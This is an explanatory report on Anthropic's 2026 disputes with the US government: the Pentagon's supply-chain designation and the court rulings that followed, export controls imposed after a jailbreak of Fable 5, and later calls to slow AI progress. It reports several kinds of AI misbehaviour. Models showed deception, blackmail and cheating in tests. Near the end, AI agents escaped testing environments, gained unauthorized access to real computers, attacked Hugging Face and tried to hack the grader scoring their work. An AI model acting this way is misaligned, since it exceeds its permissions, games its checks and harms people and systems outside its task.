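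Amodei argued that developers can't reliably predict what their models will do, and that tests had already turned up deception, blackmail and cheating. He expected some of these odd behaviors to be both persistent and destructive, and thought the harm could grow to threaten all of humanity as models become more capable. A model might learn from science fiction that AIs rebel, for example, or conclude that it is playing a video game in which it must defeat everyone else. He rejected the stronger argument that advanced AI will inevitably seek power and destroy humanity, because he thought its supporters had mistaken a vague theory about incentives for proof.

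He also accepted part of his critics' complaint. He wrote that some of the least sensible people had dominated the discussion of AI risk in 2023 and 2024, using language that sounded like religion or science fiction and demanding extreme measures without enough evidence. He thought this had made a backlash inevitable. He wanted only limited rules for the time being, but he wrote that the world was "considerably closer to real danger in 2026 than we were in 2023", and complained that some US policymakers denied that AI posed any risks.

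Amodei also ridiculed Trump's decision, announced only weeks before, to allow sales of advanced chips to China. At Davos that month and again in the essay, he said this was like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea and boasting that Boeing had made the casings.

The essay also called for firm limits on how democracies use AI for surveillance and autonomous weapons. Anthropic was negotiating with the Pentagon over the same limits at the time.

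### The Pentagon's demand

In fall 2025, the Defense Department discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, its internal AI platform. It told Anthropic to remove every usage restriction and let the military and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses." Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, lists these facts as undisputed.

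Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare, in which a model could pick out a target, decide to attack and fire without a human decision. The department had already been using Claude under both bans when it granted Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting.

Amodei explained the limits in emails to Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. He argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough to choose whom to kill. Anthropic also believed that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the department switch to another supplier.

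The Pentagon also had a serious argument. Elected leaders and the officers under them, not a private company, are responsible for military decisions, and soldiers who depend on a tool in combat need to know it will work. Michael said in a court declaration that at a negotiating meeting on December 4, the day of Amodei's visit to Washington, Anthropic's leaders had told the department it would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of the limits. No commander would want to make that call during an attack. Michael also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation, though Amodei had told the department, before it punished the company, that Anthropic had no objection.

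Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said the department had many other vendors that had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a formal finding that a supplier endangers national security, which restricts its use in defense work. Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to provide Claude without restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile, since the department would have little reason to force Anthropic to provide Claude if it considered Claude too dangerous to use.

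On February 26, Amodei publicly refused, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" provide the access the department wanted.

### February 27 and the designation

At 3:47 p.m. on February 27, before the deadline, Trump called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" run by "Leftwing nut jobs" and ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology. Departments that relied on Claude would have six months to phase it out. He threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if Anthropic didn't help.

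Hegseth followed a little over an hour later, accusing Anthropic of "arrogance and betrayal" and of hiding behind "the sanctimonious rhetoric of 'effective altruism'". He announced the supply-chain designation and said that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic". Taken literally, this would have barred military suppliers from using Claude even for work unrelated to their military contracts.

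Agencies outside the dispute obeyed Trump within days. The Department of Veterans Affairs suspended access to Claude, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission rejected a request to authorize it.

The formal designation reached Anthropic on March 4. It rested on a four-page memo that Michael had written on March 2, three days after Trump and Hegseth announced the punishment. Michael warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behavior in the middle of a military operation. He wrote that the company had become a greater risk when it:

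- insisted on terms that would restrict the department beyond what the law requires
- asked for a role in approving operations
- began "engaging in an increasingly hostile manner through the press"
- questioned the use of its technology during active operations

The list includes both contract terms and speech, and the courts later disagreed about which had mattered. No item on it is a warning about extinction or AI escaping human control.

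Michael also kept negotiating. On the morning of March 4, he sent Amodei new contract language with the note "I think we are very close here." It seems unlikely that he would have done so if he had thought he was dealing with a saboteur.

### The leaked memo

On the same day, The Information published a memo that Amodei had sent to employees on February 27, hours after the Pentagon announced it was cutting ties with Anthropic. OpenAI had just announced its own deal with the Pentagon. According to Lin's order, Amodei dismissed the safety measures in that deal as "safety theater" and described much of the messaging from OpenAI and the Pentagon as "just straight up lies". He told employees that the Pentagon disfavored Anthropic because it had not supported Trump, had backed AI regulation and had held to its limits.

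On March 5, Amodei publicly apologized for the memo's tone. He said he had written it on a difficult day and that it did not reflect his considered views. He kept Anthropic's two limits and announced that the company would challenge the designation in court.

This is the clearest case in the conflict of an executive taking back something he had said about the administration. Michael cited the article about the memo in a declaration on March 17, and government lawyers relied on it to defend the designation. The memo can't have caused the designation, which Hegseth had signed the day before the article appeared. It may have helped kill the contract, since the emails between Michael and Amodei in the court record end on March 4, but Lin did not find that it did.

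The memo is poor evidence that warning about catastrophic risk brought a penalty. Amodei was apologizing for the memo's harsh words about the Pentagon and a competitor, which he had never meant to publish.

### What Anthropic had to prove

Anthropic sued on March 9, arguing among other things that the government had committed First Amendment retaliation, the unlawful punishment of a person or company for protected speech. Under the test Lin applied, the company had to show that:

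1. it had engaged in protected speech
2. the government had done something that would discourage "a person of ordinary firmness" from speaking again
3. the speech was a substantial motivating factor in what the government did

If Anthropic proved all three, the government could still win by showing that it would have acted the same way without the speech, not merely that it could have.

That last defense was crucial. Anthropic would lose if Hegseth would have blacklisted any supplier that refused his contract term, however quietly, even if he was also furious about Amodei's interviews. Anthropic would win if he banned it more widely because it had criticized him in public, and would otherwise only have found another supplier for the Pentagon.

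Anthropic had to bring two cases because Hegseth had relied on two laws. One, which began as a 2010 provision, lets the defense secretary exclude risky suppliers from sensitive national security systems. Anthropic challenged its use in Lin's court in San Francisco, along with the two social media posts. The other, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, requires companies to take challenges under it directly to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington.

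### The spring orders

On March 26, Lin temporarily blocked Trump's directive, Hegseth's post and the designation under the older law. She wrote that if the Pentagon was worried about its chain of command, it "could just stop using Claude". She called the government's measures "classic illegal First Amendment retaliation", as quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool*. Michael called her decision "a disgrace" and said it contained dozens of factual errors.

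On April 8, three judges of the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the designation under the 2018 act. MeriTalk reported that they weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judges managing how the military obtains AI during a war. They also saw no evidence that the dispute was stopping Anthropic from speaking while the case went on. In the order, they identified the company's refusal to accept the Pentagon's terms as what prompted the designation, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026).

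Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, called the decision "a resounding victory for military readiness" in a post quoted by WFMD. He argued that the military needs full access to any model built into its sensitive systems, and that operational control belongs to the commander in chief, "not a tech company". But the decision applied only while the case continued, and the judges put the case on a fast schedule.

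### August: Lin rules for Anthropic

Lin issued her final ruling on August 27. The government had argued that Anthropic's statements were part of a contract negotiation and therefore weren't protected speech. Lin disagreed, because Amodei had been debating how far the government should go in using the most advanced AI, which is a matter of public concern even when a contract is at stake.

The government didn't dispute that its actions would deter others from speaking. Lin cited a brief from 38 employees of major AI companies, who warned that punishing Anthropic would discourage debate among the people best placed to understand AI's potential for "catastrophic misuse". This warning is the most direct link in the case to talk of catastrophic risk, but it concerns what might happen to other speakers, not why the government punished Anthropic.

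Lin relied on the insults, the timing and Michael's memo to establish motive. She read the accusation that Anthropic had tried to "strong-arm" the Pentagon as a complaint about public pressure, because the private talks had been respectful. She also noted that Hegseth first raised the designation after news of the dispute came out, and that the government announced the punishment the day after Amodei's public refusal.

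Some of this evidence is weaker than Lin suggested. Trump accused Anthropic of trying to strong-arm the department and "force them to obey their Terms of Service", which most naturally refers to the contract limits. February 27 was also the deadline Hegseth had set three days earlier, so the timing fits punishment for refusing the contract as well as punishment for speaking.

Michael's memo is better evidence, because he listed Anthropic's conduct "through the press" among his reasons for distrusting the company. The breadth of the punishment is even better evidence. The Pentagon could have protected its own systems by replacing Claude, without stopping military suppliers from using it for unrelated work. Trump also didn't need to ban Claude from agencies that play no role in national security.

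The government replied that it would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused quietly. Lin pointed out that the two limits had been in place for two years without Anthropic losing the department's trust. The government had also told her it feared that Anthropic might secretly alter a model regardless of what the contract said. She took this as a concession that accepting the terms would not have saved the company.

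She then considered the more lenient *Pickering* test, under which courts weigh a contractor's right to speak against the government's interests as a customer. She thought it didn't apply because the government had told private companies not to deal with Anthropic, which went well beyond managing its own contracts. She added that Anthropic would win even under that test. At the hearing, she had asked whether the government could end a contract solely to stop public criticism of the president, and its lawyer was "reticent to offer" a yes or no.

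Lin also found that the government had denied Anthropic a fair chance to respond before punishing it, and that the designation had no adequate basis. By then the government had stopped defending the claim that Anthropic could interfere with Claude during an operation. The company can't view, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon has installed it. MeriTalk reported that Lin's ruling permanently blocked the designation under the older law but left the Pentagon free to choose another AI supplier lawfully.

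### September: the D.C. Circuit rules for the Pentagon

Less than a month later, the D.C. Circuit upheld the Pentagon's use of the 2018 act by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the majority opinion in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), and Judge Neomi Rao joined it.

Katsas was more concerned with what Anthropic had already built into Claude than with whether the company could access the Pentagon's computers. Anthropic trains its models to follow a written constitution and to refuse some requests. Those restrictions had stopped Claude from doing what government users asked "on more than one occasion", he wrote. There had also been a dispute over whether the contract allowed Claude to be used in an ongoing overseas operation. He concluded that the department had good reason to doubt that Claude would perform when needed.

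He rejected the First Amendment claim, finding that the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing "a contract term that the Department deemed essential", not for supporting more regulation of AI. He also found that Anthropic had received prompt notice and a fair opportunity to contest the decision afterward.

The third judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, dissented over whether Anthropic fell within the act's definition of a supply-chain risk, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. She had sharply criticized the designation at oral argument in May.

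The decision did not overturn Lin's ruling. In a filing quoted by MLex's *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation* (2026), the government had told the D.C. Circuit that the designations were "distinct agency actions". So Lin's ruling still blocked Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's boycott, but the Pentagon could keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' Pentagon work.

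### Why the courts disagreed

| | Lin, August 27 | D.C. Circuit majority, September 25 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Actions reviewed | Trump's directive, Hegseth's post and the designation under the older law | The exclusion of Claude under the 2018 act |
| Who must pose the risk under the law | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Main reason for the government's action | Anthropic's public criticism | Anthropic's refusal of a contract term |
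| Risk from Claude | No greater than from any other opaque AI model | Real, because Anthropic trains restrictions into it |

The conservative American Enterprise Institute (AEI) noted after the spring orders that the different laws partly explained the different results. Under the older law, the Pentagon had to show a risk that an adversary would sabotage or subvert its systems. An American company that openly states its terms and offers to help its customer leave fits that description poorly. The 2018 act covers any person who might "manipulate" a product to disrupt its use, so a supplier may qualify without being an adversary.

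The majority's reading of that act is open to question. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, objected that the judges had relied on a dictionary for key parts of the ruling, although Congress had described the threats it had in mind. CCIA, a technology trade association that had supported Anthropic in court, complained in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the decision left contractors less sure what might count as a risk. Software companies routinely build limits into their products, and the ruling gives them little idea which limits could get them excluded.

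Lin and the D.C. Circuit disagreed about free speech partly because Lin was reviewing more, including a presidential attack on the company and a boycott of it, both of which look like punishment. The D.C. Circuit was reviewing a narrower decision about what the Pentagon buys, which a contract dispute explains more naturally. The wording of the laws can't explain this disagreement, because the First Amendment applies equally to both.

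The judges were also discussing different speech. Katsas rejected the idea that the Pentagon had punished Anthropic for supporting AI regulation, while Lin found that the government had punished it for publicly criticizing the Pentagon's demands. Both could be right on those points, but they conflict on what caused the designation, because Hegseth announced it once, relied on largely the same reasoning under both laws and presumably had the same motives each time.

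Politics may also have played a part. Trump appointed Katsas and Rao, who had both worked in his first administration, and Biden appointed Lin. But Republican presidents had appointed all three appeals judges, according to Ars Technica's *Trump-appointed judges refuse to block Trump blacklisting of Anthropic AI tech* (2026), and one of them, Henderson, still dissented.

Anthropic's refusal of the contract term probably triggered the break, and the public criticism probably made the punishment harsher. Hegseth had threatened to impose the designation if Anthropic rejected the term, and nothing suggests he would have done so if it had accepted. A contract dispute alone doesn't explain why he tried to cut the company off from every military supplier.

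### Did the earlier warnings contribute?

Anthropic's leaders had been warning about catastrophic risk since at least 2023, and the Pentagon kept buying from the company. It awarded Anthropic its $200 million agreement two years after Amodei signed the statement on extinction. Altman had signed the same statement, and OpenAI won a Pentagon deal on the day Anthropic lost its own. If the Pentagon had been punishing people for talking about extinction, it would probably have punished OpenAI too.

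There is some evidence on the other side. The Pentagon included all of *The Adolescence of Technology* in the official record of its decision, along with an interview Amodei gave The New York Times in February. But the essay passages that Lin discussed concern surveillance, autonomous weapons and "AI-enabled totalitarianism", not extinction or models that escape control. Hegseth's sneer at effective altruism, which Sacks had also attacked, suggests that he disliked the company's outlook as well as its contract terms. Amodei told employees that support for regulation was one reason the government disfavored Anthropic, but he was writing in anger and had no inside knowledge of Hegseth's motives.

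The essay also gave the Pentagon's side a useful argument. Amodei had explained that Anthropic trains Claude at the level of "identity, character, values, and personality" to make it safer, and Katsas quoted those words when describing how the company restricts what Claude will do. Amodei wanted to reassure people who feared losing control of AI, but a general might reasonably worry about a weapon system that has its own values.

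The most important link between Anthropic's warnings and its break with the Pentagon is indirect, because the beliefs behind the warnings also led the company to refuse the contract. Anthropic told the Pentagon that dropping its two limits would "erode the very purpose for which our company was founded". The refusal hurt Anthropic in ways that the warnings alone had not, so an executive at another company could conclude that it was safe to talk about catastrophe as long as their company did what the Pentagon asked.

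### The request for a rehearing

On October 13, Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to reconsider its September decision, either before the same three judges or before the full court. It argued that the decision gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors even when there is no evidence of hostility or bad motive, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). It also argued that Hegseth had skipped the advance notice that Congress required. The petition warned more broadly that US companies would risk punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*.

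The exclusion stands until the court acts. The court had not decided by November 20, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably take the case. He pointed to three major cases since 2018 in which the D.C. Circuit had reversed rulings that favored the executive branch. That is a small sample, and the full court could rehear the case and still side with the Pentagon.

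## April to August 2026: when the government acted on the danger itself

The Pentagon broke with Anthropic mainly over contract terms, but in June 2026 the Commerce Department restricted two of the company's models because officials thought the models were dangerous. For two months, Anthropic had been warning the public and those officials about what such models could do. A company that gives this kind of warning risks more than insults on X, because the government may believe the warning and restrict the company's models.

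### The Mythos announcement

On April 7, the day before the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the Pentagon's designation, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not plan to release to the public. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that AI could now beat "all but the most skilled humans" at finding and exploiting software flaws. The model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security.

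Anthropic gave the model to 11 partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organizations so they could fix their software first. It expected other developers to reach the same capabilities soon, and wrote that the fallout for economies, public safety and national security "could be severe". It also published a 244-page system card, its first for a model it wasn't releasing commercially, according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*.

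This warning is mild for one about catastrophic risk. Anthropic worried about criminals and hostile states misusing a model, and it didn't predict mass death. But outsiders could check parts of the warning, which is rarely true of predictions about superintelligence. OpenBSD's maintainers, for example, had already patched the flaw. The developer Simon Willison, who wasn't among the partners, wrote on his weblog that the risks "really are credible" and that he was willing to go without access for now.

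Senior officials were alarmed. On the day of the announcement, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell called bank chief executives to the Treasury at short notice (Bloomberg Government, *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic's New AI*, 2026). Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, confirmed on Fox News that Bessent had discussed the cyber risks with the executives (Claims Journal, *Bessent, Powell Warned Bank CEOs About Anthropic Model Risks, Sources Say*, 2026).

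Vance was worried too. In a call that month with Amodei, Altman, Musk and other chief executives, he said models like Mythos could disrupt small-town banks, hospitals and water plants, according to a Wall Street Journal article, *How Anthropic's Mythos threw the White House AI strategy into chaos*. "We all need to work together on this," he told them, though he had dismissed "hand-wringing about safety" in Paris fourteen months earlier. Officials also asked Anthropic to hold off on giving Mythos to more organizations.

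Sacks, who had left his White House post in March, complained on his podcast that people were treating Mythos "like some existential threat", and said it wasn't one as long as everybody used the new tools to improve their defenses. An unnamed official accused Anthropic of "fear tactics", according to Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026). Sacks had made the same charge in October, but it was harder to sustain once the vice president and the treasury secretary were repeating the warning.

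### The meeting on April 17

Ten days after the announcement, Amodei met Bessent and Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff. A Trump adviser told Axios that the quarrel had been "elevated to Susie to hear Dario out" and find a way forward. According to Axios' *Bessent and Wiles met Anthropic's Amodei in sign of thaw* (2026), both sides wanted to keep the Pentagon dispute separate from everything else. Both sides later called the meeting productive, and Anthropic's spokesperson listed "AI safety" among their shared priorities. When reporters asked Trump about the meeting, he said "I have no idea" (Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Meeting Was Productive, White House Says* (2026)).

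One US official told Axios that every agency except the Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's technology. Another complained that the company was using "this Mythos cyber weapon to find friendly ears in the government" and succeeding. By the end of April, White House staff were drafting an executive action that one source described as a way to "save face and bring em back in" (Axios' *White House workshops plan to bring back Anthropic* (2026)).

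At first, the warning seems to have helped Anthropic. It got Amodei a meeting with two of the most powerful people in the administration seven weeks after the president had called his company's leaders "nut jobs". But agencies also wanted to use Mythos to find security holes in their own systems, and a company with an equally frightening warning but nothing to offer would probably have gotten less attention.

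The alarm also slowly led to new policy. Cai, Sakellariadis and colleagues (2026) reported in *Scott Bessent has been raising the alarm on AI policy* that Bessent thought Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, was moving too slowly to protect banks and infrastructure. Hassett compared the oversight he expected to the Food and Drug Administration's drug approval, which upset the administration's free-market allies. The order Trump finally signed on June 2 was much milder. It set up a voluntary system in which developers could offer their most powerful models to the government up to 30 days before releasing them to trusted partners, and it barred mandatory licensing.

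### June 12

Anthropic released two versions of a new model on June 9. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 was the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, for a small group of trusted partners.

Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, then found a way around Fable's safeguards (a jailbreak) that made it identify some software flaws. On June 11 Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, called Bessent about it. At 5:21 p.m. the next day, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to block every foreign national, in the US or abroad, from using either model, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationalities in real time, so it shut both models off for everyone.

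The department used export controls, which restrict the transfer of sensitive technology to foreigners. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, wrote that the government had never before enforced them to control access to an AI model. He thought the legal basis was plausible, unlike that of the Pentagon's designation, but doubted that letting a foreigner use a model over the internet counts as an export. An essay from the Harvard Law Review considered the argument that it does, because a foreign developer can copy a model's abilities by asking it a huge number of questions and training on the replies. Anthropic had often warned about this kind of copying, so the government could have cited the company's own warnings against it, although the essay found that the existing rules for software mostly favored Anthropic.

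Sacks gave the administration's side on X the next day. He said a "highly credible trusted partner" of both Anthropic and the government had found the jailbreak, and that Amodei had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. He argued that only the bypassed safeguards separated a consumer product from a cyber weapon, and that Anthropic had put keeping the product on sale ahead of safety. He said the government had acted "reluctantly" and that "the ball is in Anthropic's court" (Tom's Hardware). A senior White House official told Politico that the controls came after hours of "begging" Anthropic to cooperate, according to IAPP, a privacy professionals' association.

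Other officials said they had begun to lose trust in Anthropic before the jailbreak. According to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), the White House had threatened Anthropic with export controls a couple of weeks earlier, after learning that a foreign entity with ties to the Chinese Communist Party had access to Mythos. A source close to Anthropic said the entity was a global telecom company and that Anthropic had cut it off without needing a threat. One official said, "They screwed us," recalling that during the spring thaw "some of us said it was time to give them a chance."

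Anthropic called the order a misunderstanding. It wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the flaws in the demonstration it had reviewed were minor and already known, and that other companies' public models could find them without a jailbreak. Nobody had found a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities. The company argued that if a narrow jailbreak was enough to recall a model, no frontier developer could release anything. It also told Axios that the government had explicitly approved Fable's release, and a source close to the company denied that Anthropic had refused to resolve the problem.

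The company still argued that the government should be able to block unsafe models through a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts", but said this order met none of those standards. Amodei had called for such a power, with protections against political favoritism, earlier the same month.

On June 14, Alex Stamos, Facebook's former security chief, published an open letter asking the government to reverse the order. Nearly 150 security leaders signed it, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). They argued that the jailbreak only let people check code for security problems, which defenders do every day, and that models like Mythos were "quite good" at finding flaws but "not uniquely good" (SC Media).

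That argument was useful to Anthropic but hard to reconcile with its April announcement, which had called Mythos a leap beyond earlier models. Either Anthropic had overstated the leap or competitors had caught up within ten weeks. Anthropic itself made a narrower claim. It still said that Mythos 5 was better at this work than any other model, but maintained that the jailbreak hadn't unlocked those abilities in Fable. Both statements can be true, but an official who had spent the spring hearing about Mythos's abilities was unlikely to be reassured that the jailbreak hadn't unlocked them.

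### How the controls ended

Anthropic sent technical staff to Washington and spent two weeks going through the evidence with the government and Amazon. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that all eight other models it named, including one of Anthropic's own small, cheap ones, could reproduce the most worrying result in Amazon's report. Anthropic still trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that watches for dangerous requests, which blocked the technique more than 99% of the time. The classifier also blocked harmless programming requests more often.

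The government let some US organizations use Mythos 5 again on June 26. It lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable was available again the next day. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks and fix them, report malicious activity, and work with the government on protocols for future models, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the restrictions.

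Anthropic says the Commerce Department's testers found both the old and the new safeguards "extraordinarily strong". If so, the original danger was smaller than Sacks claimed, and the new classifier did more to settle the dispute than to add protection.

### Real danger or an old grudge?

Several facts support the view that officials were sincere. Bessent, whom Jassy called, was already worried about Mythos in April, when he was helping to repair relations with Anthropic. Amazon had billions of dollars invested in Anthropic, so its warning would have sounded credible, although Roytburg (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO pitch has a new problem*, noted that Amazon also sells competing models. Fable's safeguards were the main thing keeping Mythos-level abilities from the public, and officials had little time to work out how large the hole in them was. They also lifted the controls after 18 days, which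 they had no need to do if they wanted to ruin the company.

But GPT-5.5 could find the same flaws, and OpenAI went on selling it. Rozenshtein noted reports that the government had no plans for similar controls on comparable models. Some of the officials' complaints had nothing to do with security. They objected that Anthropic had enlisted an expert they considered a "radical Democrat", and one source told Axios that the solution might be an "attitude fix" so that "everyone feels safe, secure and happy". Hegseth wrote of the Pentagon's decision to expel Anthropic that "Every passing day proves why that was the right move".

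Amazon's report set off the ban, but some technologists blamed Anthropic's own warnings. The Financial Times found that 5 in every 1,000 words in statements by the company and Amodei in 2026 concerned risk, regulation or restrictions, against 0.6 for OpenAI and Altman (Ars Technica's *How Anthropic may have talked itself into an AI export ban* (2026)). This shows that Anthropic talked about these subjects more, but not that doing so led to the ban.

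OpenAI is a better test because it released a model with similar abilities that same month. The government asked the company to limit GPT-5.6 before release, and a source told Axios that officials intervened because the model had "Mythos-like" capability (Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026)).

| | Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | OpenAI's GPT-5.6 |
| --- | --- | --- |
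| When the government stepped in | Three days after release | Before release |
| How | A binding order | A request |
| Who kept access | Nobody at first, because Anthropic couldn't screen out foreigners | About 20 partners, which the government approved one by one |
| Wait for the public | 19 days without Fable | 13 days from limited preview to full release |
| Official position afterwards | The Commerce Department may reimpose the controls | "No such permission is required or granted" |

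The number of partners comes from Quartz (2026). The last quotation is from a White House official who was disputing that the government had given OpenAI a "green light" (Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026)). OpenAI complied, but wrote that such a process shouldn't become "the long-term default".

OpenAI talked about risk far less than Anthropic did and still had to wait almost two weeks, so a quieter Anthropic would probably have faced some restriction too. The models' capabilities do less to explain why officials made a request of OpenAI but gave Anthropic an order. OpenAI had been briefing officials on its model since before the dispute over Fable, and they trusted it enough to ask. With Anthropic, they were dealing with a jailbreak in a model already on sale and a long history of bad feeling. The government probably acted out of real concern, but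 distrust helps explain why it used an order. However, officials approached OpenAI after the uproar over Fable, and may have handled it more gently because of that.

### What other developers might learn

Suppose a developer discovers that its new model has a dangerous capability. If it says so publicly, it expects the government to keep the model off the market for 20 days. If it keeps quiet, there is a 25% chance that officials find out anyway, impose the same 20 days and add more days as a penalty for hiding the danger. With these invented numbers, keeping quiet means less time off the market on average if the added penalty is shorter than 60 days. A government that restricts models when it learns of a danger, without punishing concealment much more heavily, rewards companies for keeping quiet.

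Fable's case suggests that silence is riskier than this, because one of Anthropic's investors tested the model within days of its release and went to the Treasury. Customers and rivals test new models constantly, so the chance of discovery may be well above 25%. If it were 80%, an added penalty of more than five days would make disclosure the better choice.

OpenAI's experience suggests that telling the government early and privately is safer than either silence or a public warning. OpenAI got a request instead of an order. Private disclosure is better for security than hiding the problem, but it leaves outsiders with less to examine. Stamos and the other signatories could challenge the government's reasoning because Anthropic had described the dispute in public. When Anthropic got Fable back, it moved partway toward private disclosure by promising the government earlier access to new models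 and a look at its misuse reports before publication.

The order may also discourage people from reporting flaws. Chris Wysopal, a founder of the security company Veracode who signed the letter, told Roytburg that the normal response to a jailbreak is to tell the developer and let it fix the flaw. A researcher who relies on Fable might now hesitate to report a small flaw if everyone could lose access to the model as a result. To make that less likely, Anthropic proposed scoring each jailbreak on how much it adds to an attacker's abilities, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to find. A bypass that reveals what cheaper models already reveal would score low, and officials would have less reason to shut a model down over it.

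## September to December 2026: calls to slow down, the "hoax" charge and the midterm elections

In June, the government and Anthropic had argued about how people might misuse a dangerous model, but that summer models caused trouble without anyone misusing them. After OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, OpenAI and Anthropic announced about a week apart that their systems had escaped testing environments and gained unauthorized access to real computers, according to the Associated Press's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). Both companies paused some tests while they added monitoring.

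The Hugging Face attack was the more serious case. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) describes how a swarm of OpenAI's agents, models that carry out long tasks by themselves, attacked targets unrelated to their assignment. Individual agents sacrificed themselves so that the group could succeed. While the boat in Clark's 2025 essay had piled up points instead of finishing the race, these agents tried to hack the "grader" that scored their work. They injured nobody and did little economic damage.

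### Jacob Coxon resigns

On September 8, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he was quitting Anthropic and leaving the industry. He accused Anthropic and his previous employer, OpenAI, of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight.

Stanciuc (2026) explained in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Coxon considered the companies' safety work inadequate for the competitive pressure they were under, but not fake. Researchers could see the dangers but carried on because they believed a rival would move faster if they stopped. Coxon also thought private companies shouldn't be making this decision alone.

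He had worked at Anthropic for only four months and told Axios that he had not seen the company compromise safety to stay ahead, so his resignation isn't evidence of misconduct. But he worried that the company would do so: "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners."

The reply from Evan Hubinger was arguably more striking, because he still led alignment science at Anthropic and the company was about to sell shares to the public. Hubinger wrote that Coxon was right and put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade above 10%. The figure was a personal estimate, and nobody has a reliable way to calculate this probability. He thought Anthropic was making a real effort but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligent systems and wasn't clearly on track to find one.

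Sacks suggested that the resignation was "orchestrated", Hallas (2026) reported in the Washington Examiner article *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*. Basu (2026) wrote in *I am the Hoax Buster* that Sacks and his podcast co-hosts had already speculated that the wider alarm was a coordinated "psyop" connected to the election and to competition from open-source AI.

Coxon quit eight weeks before the midterms, and Amodei called for a slowdown four days later. The timing looks convenient, but Coxon gave up money by leaving two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested. He still owned OpenAI equity, which gave him a possible interest in hurting Anthropic, although he had criticized OpenAI just as harshly. It also would have been odd for Anthropic to arrange this, because he was telling the public that the company was irresponsible shortly before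 its stock-market listing.

### September 12: four companies in nine hours

Amodei's essay appeared on the morning of Saturday, September 12. He wrote that AI companies must improve their models' capabilities more slowly. He had not supported a slowdown in 2023, when people first proposed a pause, because he thought the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous AI.

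He gave two reasons for changing his mind. He said AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors. He also thought a swarm that was as badly behaved as OpenAI's but more capable could do catastrophic damage. He worried that within six to twelve months such a swarm might take over the entire internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

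Amodei proposed three steps:

1. Each frontier developer gives outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety promises. Anthropic committed to this immediately.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from their governments.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, above all China.

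He suggested that governments start the third step by banning plainly dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. Testing models before release would be harder to agree on, and a "speed limit" on AI that improves itself would be harder still. He compared the speed limit to Cold War treaties that capped missile numbers but left each side able to deter the other, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026).

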